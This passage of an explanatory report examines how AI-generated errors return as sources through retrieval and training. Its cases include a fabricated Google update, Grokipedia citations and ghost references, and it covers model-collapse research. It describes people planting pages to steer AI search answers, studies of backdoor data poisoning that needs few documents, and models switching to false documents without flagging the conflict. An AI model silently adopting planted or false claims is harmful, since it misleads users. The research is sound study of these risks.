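For large k, the factor is about 0.37, so the expected gap in the simpler system should fall below 1% of its original size within five steps. The distance between the language models took 60 steps to fall to a quarter of its original size, so the simpler system is a poor guide to how quickly language models converge. The proof also covers only whether the models come to agree, not whether what they agree on is true.

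### When lost variety leads to a false answer

Answers that converge on the same five restaurants lose variety, but all five restaurants may be good. Convergence does more harm when some of the original answers are wrong. Suppose eight of ten answers correctly give Tarn Ferries' growth as 2.5% and two give it as 17.5%. If articles are made from randomly chosen answers and the model favors neither figure, the loop has a 20% chance of eventually settling on the false one.

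On average, the answers would be no less accurate than before, since 80% of such loops would settle on the right figure. But someone who asked the original system twice had a 32% chance of getting two different figures, which could alert them to an error. After the loop has settled, they get the same figure every time. Several simulations of retrieval measure only average accuracy, so they would miss this change.

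The risk is higher than 20% if the model prefers the page with the false figure, and lower if it can recognise the mistake. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* shows how a preference for generated text can lead to wrong answers. When models were given a Wikipedia passage and one they had written themselves, and only the Wikipedia passage gave the right answer, they answered correctly at most 22% of the time. They had all answered correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

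A model may also know the right answer from training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether this keeps it from accepting a wrong document. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and changed the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. Telling a model to trust its memory would therefore make it miss many corrections.

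The further a false value was from the truth, the less often the models accepted it. For a drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o accepted a document that listed 45 mg but not one that listed 300 mg. Models were also less likely to follow a document when they had given their own answer a high probability. Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document and keeps the more confident answer. The better version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but it also made the model ignore correct documents more often.

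GPT-4o followed a false document 58% of the time, and 38% of the time when it was also given four other documents on the subject. These extra documents would help less in a closed loop, where they increasingly repeat the same answer. The model's memory also helps little with recent facts. Without a document, GPT-4o got only 9% of the news questions right.

These models are from 2024, but newer ones still follow false documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result by Sun and colleagues for GPT-5.2, which Druck and Smith used in their larger runs. On tasks that depended on what it had learned in training, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction. The paper also cites older work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, but kept to their memory 47% of the time when researchers only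 swapped a name in an existing text. An article that a model writes from a false answer is more like the fluent passages, because it is fluent and consistent throughout.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the models told the user about the conflict. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer from memory. On most of the datasets, the models usually switched to the wrong answer in an accompanying document, and only about a third of the responses flagged a conflict. In separate writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

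The reasoning from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models often mentioned a conflict that their answers left out. If someone turns such an answer into an article, the next model to retrieve it gets the false claim without any sign of the conflict. Luo and colleagues gave the models only one document at a time, so their results don't show how often a model would follow a false page when a real search also returned correct ones.

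## Recorded cases of machine errors returning as sources

In the simulations, the researchers knew which pages a model had written because they had added those pages themselves. On the live web, showing that a machine error came back as a source requires evidence that a model made an error that somebody published, and that a model then read that text and repeated the error. Most reported cases have good evidence for only one of these steps.

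### The Google update that never happened

In September 2025, Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO, getting web pages to rank well), asked the AI search service Perplexity for news in her field. As Ray recounts in *The AI Slop Loop*, the answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that emphasised deeper expertise. Core updates are broad changes that Google makes to its ranking system, and this one never happened. Ray recognised the mistake at once because Google hadn't named a core update in years, it already had a search feature called Perspectives, and she would have received many messages about a real update.

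Perplexity's answer cited two posts from SEO agencies' blogs, and Ray identified both as AI-generated. She doesn't explain how she could tell, though for similar articles about a later update she points to AI-generated images and lists of "winners and losers" that named no sites. The evidence that the two posts were AI-generated is therefore her expert judgment. There is stronger evidence that Perplexity used them, because it displayed them as its sources.

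Ray tweeted about the error, and Perplexity's chief executive tagged his head of search in the replies. But in spring 2026, more than six months later, Ray found that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of search results) still described the update as real. When she questioned a model further, its answers suggested that it had the information to reject the claim. She says the original posts were still in search indexes.

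Other websites also present the update as fact. LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update*, a marketing agency's page marked as updated on March 19, 2026, gives the update's code name as "Perspective". Publisher Collective's *Google's September 2025 Update*, which has a staff member's byline, calls it a big shift in how Google evaluates content. Both pages are written for readers whose traffic has suddenly dropped, and the update gives them an explanation, much as the returning tourists explained Tarn Ferries' growth.

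Ray's working theory is that the claim spread through automated copying. An AI-generated article includes a hallucinated detail, sites with automated content pipelines scrape and rewrite it, and more sites copy those. An assistant that searches the web then finds plenty of pages to cite. This is plausible, but Ray didn't trace the copies. People may have written some of the pages after reading others or asking a chatbot. Two models could also have invented the same update separately, since "Perspectives" was already associated with Google and models often make the same mistakes. Comparing the pages' dates and wording would help distinguish these explanations.

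The case still comes closest to a full loop. If Ray is right about the two blog posts, one model's fabrication became another model's source. There is no evidence that Perplexity's answer was then used in a new article that another model retrieved.

Some accounts of the error introduced new errors. The marketing firm Something Inc. retells Ray's story as an experiment in which she made up the September update and planted it in AI-written blog posts. Stan Ventures opens its account by saying that Perplexity fabricated the update, though it later mentions the agency blogs. An assistant that retrieved Something Inc.'s page could correctly answer that the update never existed but still be wrong about where the false claim came from.

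### Planted pages as tests of uptake

Something Inc. may have confused the September incident with a test Ray ran in January 2026. She published an AI-generated article about another fictional core update that said Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated the claim and linked the pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated it, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. Ray deleted the article after other sites picked up the story.

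Her site was well established in the SEO field, which might have given the article an advantage. In February, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic. His post ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a South Dakota championship that he had made up. He reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that Google's AI Overviews, its Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude was not.

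In both tests, a person chose the falsehood and planted it, so the tests measure only whether it was picked up. Google also objected that few people would make such a search. It says that AI Overviews can produce poor results when there is a "data void", a subject on which hardly any pages exist, and that it is working to stop them from appearing in those cases. But a made-up event always starts in a data void, since nobody else has written about it. The "Perspective" update also started in one, and people in Ray's field had good reason to search for it.

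A later attempt to repeat the trick failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that ranked her above Germain, but the assistant still named him as champion. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American interview, Germain suggested that more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article exposing it as false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make it look better supported. One failed attempt can't establish that, but it does show that publishing a new page doesn't always change the assistant's answer.

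### ChatGPT and Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, xAI's model Grok had generated or rewritten all 885,279 articles. In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and Tech Digest reports that the answers cited Grokipedia at least nine times.

Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* lists topics on which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia, including the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in the Holocaust denier David Irving's libel trial, and the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell. ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. Gizmodo notes that the citations appeared on obscure topics, not on those where Grokipedia was known to mislead. OpenAI replied that its model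 draws on a broad range of public sources, shows its citations, and applies safety filters to links associated with severe harms.

The nine citations show that one company's model answered from text written by another company's model. By themselves, they don't show that any answer was false, since many Grokipedia entries closely resembled Wikipedia's. Proving that an error passed from one model to the other requires finding the same false statement in the entry and the answer. Aronova reports in *ChatGPT has started quoting Musk's Grokipedia* that some of Grokipedia's wording was harsher or less verified, which is a reason to check those answers claim by claim.

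Grokipedia's entry on the singer Feist dated her father's death to May 2021 but cited an article from 2017, when he was still alive. Search Engine Journal describes this mistake but doesn't report that any chatbot repeated it.

Other assistants cited Grokipedia too. Storyboard18 reports that the SEO company Ahrefs found citations to it in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Microsoft Copilot answers, 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers. The counts come without the total number of answers examined for each product, so they don't show how often each one cited the site. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*, calls Grokipedia a minor source overall. By mid-February 2026, the site had lost most of its visibility in Google's search results, which should make it harder to find for assistants that rely on Google.

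Grokipedia could also form a loop on its own by using machine-generated pages as sources. Musk said the goal was to research whatever is publicly available on the internet and correct Wikipedia's articles, and the public internet includes such pages. None of the reports above traces a particular error through that process.

### References to papers that don't exist

The best counts of the first half of the loop, in which machine errors enter published work, are of invented scholarly references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rate rose most sharply in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

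Models are a likely cause of much of this increase, but the audit can't show where each reference came from. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the researchers also mention paper mills (businesses that produce fraudulent papers) and deliberate misconduct. About one in eleven of the references that the automated check flagged was a false alarm (91% precision).

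The most detailed evidence of machine errors returning as sources concerns a single reference. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay investigates a ghost reference, meaning a citation to a non-existent work, that has 43 citations on Google Scholar. Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to known works. When it finds no match, it may create a placeholder record from the reference alone. The record has no full text, but it accumulates citations like a real paper, and a careless researcher may find and cite it.

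When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the fake paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors about the problem, but the result depended on the prompt.

That is a clear example of a model accepting a false reference from a page that repeats it. But a person may have made the original error. Some of the papers that cite the ghost reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, though Tay warns that their sources are so poor that the dates may be wrong. People were spreading false references long before chatbots. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated in 2003 that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it. The rest presumably copy many of their references, including the mistakes, from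 other papers.

The biomedical audit may have missed the fabricated references that have spread furthest. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the work did not appear in any of four databases, including Google Scholar. If the audit accepted placeholder records as matches, a ghost reference with 43 citations would have passed as real.

Tay also describes a way to prevent invented references in academic search tools. The model cites each document it has retrieved only by an identification code. An ordinary program checks that the code belongs to one of those documents and replaces it with the full reference. The model never writes the author, title or year, so it can't invent them, though it can still misdescribe the paper's findings. This works well with a curated database. An assistant that searches the open web would first have to find a reliable record for each work.

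### Machine translation on Greenlandic Wikipedia

On September 12, 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed in two decades. One of the committee's reasons, given in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, was that most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had added text from experimental machine translators and later from AI tools such as Google Translate, and the committee found that these often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been finding and deleting such text.

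This is strong evidence for the first half of the loop. The second half would happen through training. When a language has few pages online, a few hundred bad articles can make up a large share of a model's training data in that language. A nonsense word from one machine translator could then appear in the output of the next, and someone could use that output to write more articles.

The committee's decision doesn't document this step. To test it, a researcher could look for an invented word or impossible grammatical form that first appeared in a machine-translated article, and check whether later models use it more often than earlier ones. Even then, two translation systems might make the same mistake independently because both had too little Greenlandic text to learn from.

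Closing the site prevents new articles but doesn't remove the old ones from copies of the web that developers may already have collected. The committee also decided to move any remaining content to the Wikimedia Incubator, a site for new language editions, so some of the text may stay online.

### How accurate Google's AI Overviews are

The AI company Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times by running 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. The newspaper's report, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), compares results before and after Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews.

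| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the cited pages didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |

With Gemini 3, 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported. An overview counts as correct if it answers the question. Full support is a much stricter standard, because the cited pages must back up every claim in the overview, even an aside.

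Google's spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes", because its benchmark, SimpleQA, contains errors and doesn't reflect what people actually search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a smaller version that Google fact-checked. That largely answers the objection about errors but not the one about searches, since ordinary searches may be much easier than SimpleQA's questions, which its designers made difficult on purpose.

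The second objection matters most for the report's widely repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that people's questions are as hard as the benchmark's.

The figures for support depend on Oumi's own detection model, which the company promotes, and the hand check Oumi describes covered only 25 accurate overviews. Its program also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to. If Gemini had used another part of the same page, a supported claim would have counted as unsupported, so 56% may be too high.

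Oumi didn't measure how many of the cited pages were AI-generated, so its error rate doesn't measure how often machine errors return as sources. Some of the errors have simpler causes. AI Overviews said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. One cited page gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. In another case, the overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, though it linked to the Hall's own list of inductees, which includes him.

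Searching the web also seems to correct more errors than it introduces, at least on questions like these. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and the company says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

### What recorded cases can establish

The cases differ in which half of the loop they document and in who noticed the problem.

| Case | Did a model make the original error? | Did a later model repeat it? | Who noticed |
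|---|---|---|---|
| "Perspective" update | Yes, in Ray's judgment | Yes | A specialist in the subject |
| Grokipedia | Yes, in some entries | Models cited the site, but a citation alone doesn't prove an error | Journalists running tests |
| Ghost reference with 43 citations | Unknown, possibly a person | Yes | The supposed authors |
| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Yes | Not shown | The administrator and the committee |
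| Hot-dog championship | No, a person planted it | Yes | The person who planted it |

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and the "Perspective" update is nearly that well documented. Removing the remaining doubt would require an admission from the agencies or records of how they produced the posts.

The table contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it can't show how often the loop occurs. Ray knew her subject well enough to doubt a plausible answer, but other discoveries depended on luck. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned of a suspicious reference when Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers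 to a network of fake articles* describes how the data scientist Elle O'Brien similarly found a rewritten copy of her own preprint, with six invented authors. Errors that don't involve a living researcher's name, such as an assistant's wrong growth rate for Tarn Ferries, don't trigger such notifications.

The recorded cases could also overstate how common these errors are. Journalists look for striking failures, and heavy coverage of one may give the impression that many occurred. Counting cases can't show whether the true rate is high or low, because nobody knows what share of the errors gets noticed.

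A model's citations can't establish where it got a false claim. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools and found that they invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. A model may therefore take a false claim from one page and cite another.

To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of answers to questions people really ask. For each false answer, they would have to find out whether the claim came from a retrieved page and whether a model introduced the error there. Oumi's data include the answers, the correct values and the cited passages, but not who or what wrote the pages.

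## What training on generated text does to later models

Training on older models' text can harm a new model in two separate ways. The model may lose quality or variety (model collapse), or it may learn a particular false claim, such as that Tarn Ferries grew by 17.5%.

### How sampling loses rare items

Collapse can start from chance alone. Roll a fair die ten times, and the chance that a given face never comes up is

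$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.16$$

A new die shows each face with the frequency it had in those ten rolls. If no six came up, the new die can never show a six, and neither can any later die based on its rolls. The first round has a 73% chance of losing at least one face. After a few dozen rounds, usually only one face is left. Each face's chance of being the last one left equals its probability on the original die. The same rule explains the retrieval loop's 20% chance of settling on the false growth figure.

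Many facts are rare even in a training set of trillions of words. If a fact would appear in a new dataset once on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear at all, however large the dataset is. If it would appear five times on average, that chance falls to 0.7%.

The settings used to generate text can make rare items even rarer. If a model gives one continuation a 1% chance and the only alternative 99%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the first only about once in 10,000 times. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), such settings and finite samples both remove rare items from the tails of the distribution, and models trained on the resulting text lose skills.

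Numbers that vary continuously can lose their spread too. Suppose a model learns how long articles are by fitting a normal distribution, or bell curve. It then generates M article lengths, and the next model fits a new curve to those by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes them most probable. This method slightly underestimates the variance on average, so after n generations

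$$E[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2$$

After 50 generations, the expected variance falls by about 39% when M is 100 and by 0.005% when M is one million.

The standard correction of dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The expected variance stays constant only because a few runs with a very large variance balance the many in which it shrinks. In a typical run with M = 100, the variance falls to about 60% of its starting value after 50 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, because developers can't afford to train many sequences of models and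 average the results.

### The experiment behind the term

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. They name three sources of error that can compound over generations. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, as with the die. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, as a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data.

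The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model read each block of 64 tokens and predicted the next 64. The researchers then trained the next generation on these predictions, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with somewhat confused sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model responded to the same passage by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

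The damage was smaller on average than this example suggests. The researchers measured it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when it predicts real text. In the 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, they found only minor degradation.

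The program also generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This cuts off the tails of the distribution from the first generation onwards, so the experiment may overstate how quickly ordinary sampling would lose variety. Besides losing variety, later generations produced some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues interpret as accumulated errors. Penalizing repeated phrases didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

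*SIGMA* (2026) tested whether the damage has to build up in the weights. It ran 50 generations of fine-tuning, restarting each one from the same base model, so only the generated data carried over. The outputs still gradually became less varied, though the effect was mild.

### Keeping the old data

The earlier experiments mostly replaced each generation's data with the output of the latest model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object mainly that existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained.

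They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output joins all the earlier data, using a linear regression that later models refit to earlier models' predictions. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples that each generation adds. The test error after n generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

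Under replacement, each generation adds as much error as the one before. Under accumulation, the i-th generation's data make up 1/i of the training set when they are added, so their noise moves the fitted line 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Because the sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, the total squared error added stays below about 1.64 times what the first generation adds.

The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. It includes a third case, in which the data are entirely synthetic but the dataset grows as fast as it would under accumulation.

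| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Training on more synthetic data slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it. Keeping the original data in the training set stops the growth, although the error can still end up 64% higher than the first model's.

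Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, starting each generation from scratch. When generated stories replaced the earlier training data, the models became worse at predicting the test stories, and by the eighth generation one was producing words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers added generated stories to the earlier data instead, later models predicted the test stories as well as the first model or better. Models still got worse when the replacement datasets were as large as the accumulated ones, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference.

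GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories in this experiment. The results therefore concern the effect of keeping the starting data in the loop, and don't show that human text has a special protective effect.

Accumulation also worked less well for one kind of image model. Its error kept rising slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses but kept broad differences such as gender. A similar loss in text could be hard to see in the average error, because rare facts contribute little to it.

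Developers also can't let their training sets grow by a full copy for every model released. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a middle case in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. The error appears to stabilise in this case too, but they know of no proof that it must.

### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reply that mixing real data with synthetic data doesn't solve the problem. They analyse a single round of regression on n examples, of which a share p is synthetic. In the simplest case, when n is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

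$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

c² measures how much the synthetic labels differ from the real ones on average. Adding data shrinks only the first term, so the error levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share p falls towards zero.

"Strong Model Collapse" concludes that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that larger training sets eventually stop improving the model. But with a share of 1%, the error levels off at only one ten-thousandth of c². If d is 100 and both σ² and c² are 1, the ordinary error falls to this limit only at about a million examples. With a share of 10%, the limit is higher, and the ordinary error reaches it at about 10,000 examples.

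The formula applies to more than generated text. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so a biased set of human-written pages would have the same effect. In this analysis, generated pages do the most harm when their errors point in the same direction. Errors that cancel out add noise, which more data can reduce.

This is compatible with the result on accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues study what happens over successive generations with a fixed amount of data per generation, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues study the effect of growing the dataset while the gap between real and synthetic data stays the same. A sequence of models can have a bounded error and still benefit less from new data than it would if all the data were real.

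Their evidence from language models is weaker than the theorem. In tests with GPT-2 on children's stories, even moderate shares of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, and saw this happen in small networks that read handwritten digits but not in language models. When trained only on synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones until the dataset exceeded about 30 billion tokens, and then did worse.

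The source of the synthetic data matters too. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its mathematical setup, a model collapses only if its data can be traced back, through any number of other models, to a model that lacks a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text doesn't collapse if the model that generated it learned only from stable sources. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that some developers have deliberately used generated "textbook-style" material to train production models.

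### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. The table gives each definition and what Schaeffer's team expects to happen if developers keep collecting more data, filter it better and don't discard the old data.

| What "collapse" means | What they expect |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Unlikely |
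| Average error grows without limit | Unlikely |
| Average error rises at all | No forecast |
| Outputs lose nearly all their variety | Virtually no present threat |
| Extra data improves models at a different rate | Possible |
| Whole categories of real data vanish or merge | Likely, to an unknown extent |
| Rare data vanish | Likely, to an unknown extent |
| Models produce data unlike anything real | No forecast |

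The lack of a forecast for the last definition matters most for false claims, which can appear even when the text stays just as varied. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote the paper on accumulation, so they are partly judging their own work.

Researchers who define collapse differently can disagree about the same graph. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that the model had avoided collapse.

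Shumailov and colleagues prove in one theorem that the fitted bell curve drifts arbitrarily far from the original on average and that its variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean moves away from its original value, not because the variance shrinks. With maximum likelihood estimation, the variance shrinks fast enough to keep the expected distance bounded, so the unbounded growth also depends on how one estimates the variance.

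Newer work still uses "collapse" for two different effects. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that collapse is inevitable without real data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, a small share of synthetic data makes extra data stop helping. In the purely synthetic case that Xie and Hu describe, the model ends up producing a single outcome.

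Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise papers that prove collapse without addressing how long it takes. In the die example, the expected number of rounds until one outcome remains grows with the number of rolls. They infer that with today's datasets, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise find that forgetting is slow for simple distributions when there are many samples.

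Models can lose rare facts without collapsing entirely. Suppose a fact appears five times in a dataset, and each generation draws an entirely new dataset from the previous one. The fact then has a 42% chance of disappearing within ten generations, however large the rest of the dataset is. A fact that appears 100 times has practically no chance of disappearing that soon. Developers can prevent this loss by including the original pages in every training run.

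### Signs of collapse in released models

None of these experiments shows whether collapse is happening in the models people use. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared the variety of claims about the world made by different models from different release periods. Variety generally increased over time, and giving the models retrieved documents increased it further. This is evidence against a severe loss of variety up to 2025, when generated pages were already common on the web.

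The increase in variety from older to newer models doesn't rule out a mild loss of variety from training on generated text. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training methods, and their variety might have increased even more if their data had contained no generated text. More variety also doesn't mean more accuracy, since wrong answers can vary too.

Released models have also kept improving on many tasks, so a catastrophic collapse is not under way. Successive GPT models, for example, have made large gains in editing documents. But average scores can hide factual errors. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which fluency and factual accuracy diverged as language models trained on earlier models' output. A model may therefore write as well as its predecessor while getting more facts wrong.

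### How often a false claim has to appear

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that each time a model encounters a fact in training, the fact becomes more probable, but the gain fades as training continues on other text. A claim is therefore more likely to last if it keeps reappearing before the gain from its last appearance has faded. Because models don't learn a claim at a fixed number of appearances, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures how recall changes with the number of encounters instead of looking for a threshold.

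The same 2024 paper found that models trained on duplicated data forget faster. This suggests that a hundred rewritten versions of a false claim could have more effect than a hundred exact copies.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model then treated 8% of them as true with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500, though it may have treated some of the 8% as true without this training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, to implant a false fact, and more for less plausible facts.

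The experiments used different tests of belief, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Both used documents written to teach the falsehood, and gave them to a model that had already finished its main training. A passing mention in a web crawl should have much less effect. By either measure, three pages about Tarn Ferries would be unlikely to teach a model the 17.5% figure.

A larger training set may not weaken the effect of such claims. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same as the datasets grew, even though their share of the data fell sharply.

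Unlike a backdoor, a false claim is usually contradicted by other pages. But few pages contradict false claims about obscure or invented subjects, such as the "Perspective" update, so the backdoor result may apply better to those than to a false height for the Eiffel Tower.

Text can also transmit traits it never mentions. Xie and Hu describe a study of subliminal learning in which a model that preferred owls generated text unrelated to owls. Another copy of the same base model, trained on that text, came to prefer owls too, even though the researchers filtered the data for correct formatting. This didn't happen when the two models had different bases, so the effect seems more relevant to developers who train on their own models' output than to those who train on the web as a whole.

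### Whether a false claim displaces the truth

When training text contains both the truth and errors, what a model learns depends partly on whether the errors agree with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on deliberately contradictory data. With varied errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59% of the probability to the correct answer. But when the errors followed one coherent false rule, the models didn't filter it out at any size tested. The largest had about three billion parameters, so a frontier model with much more knowledge might behave differently.

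Copying makes a false claim easier for a model to learn, just as it makes the claim look well supported in search results. If a hundred generated articles all copy the 17.5% growth rate for Tarn Ferries from the bank, the same false figure appears a hundred times, whereas if each article invented its own rate, the true 2.5% could still be the most common figure.

A false claim can affect later decisions even after a model stops repeating it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on Facebook posts claiming that 183 people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, when the true number was 24. The researchers then asked each model for the number and checked whether its answer exceeded 50 or 100, two thresholds above the true number that might determine what someone does next.

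| | Earlier in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that gave 183 | 46% | 6% |
| Wrong results at the two thresholds | 81% | 90% |

The models had nearly stopped giving the exact false number, but most of their answers were still far too high. A test that searched only for "183" would have missed most of these errors.

The false posts account for only about 19 percentage points of the final 90% error rate. Models trained on neutral text were already wrong at 71% of the thresholds, often because they gave the number as 133. Training on corrected information lowered the error rate to 50%, but none of the final models gave the true number, including those trained on the corrections.

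## Whether filtering and verification stabilise training on generated text

In most experiments on model collapse, each model trains on whatever the previous one produced. With verification, each model generates many outputs, a verifier checks them, and the next model trains only on the ones that pass. The verifier can be a person, a program or another model.

A verifier can raise quality even if it couldn't have produced a good answer itself, because it only has to recognise one. Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of questions right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 360 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so 86% of the new training set is right. In general,

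$$\left(\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\right)_{\text{kept}} = \frac{a}{b}\left(\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\right)_{\text{generated}}$$

where a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The improvement comes entirely from the gap between a and b, which is information from outside the generating model. If the verifier shares one of the model's mistakes, filtering can strengthen it.

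### Where the loop ends up

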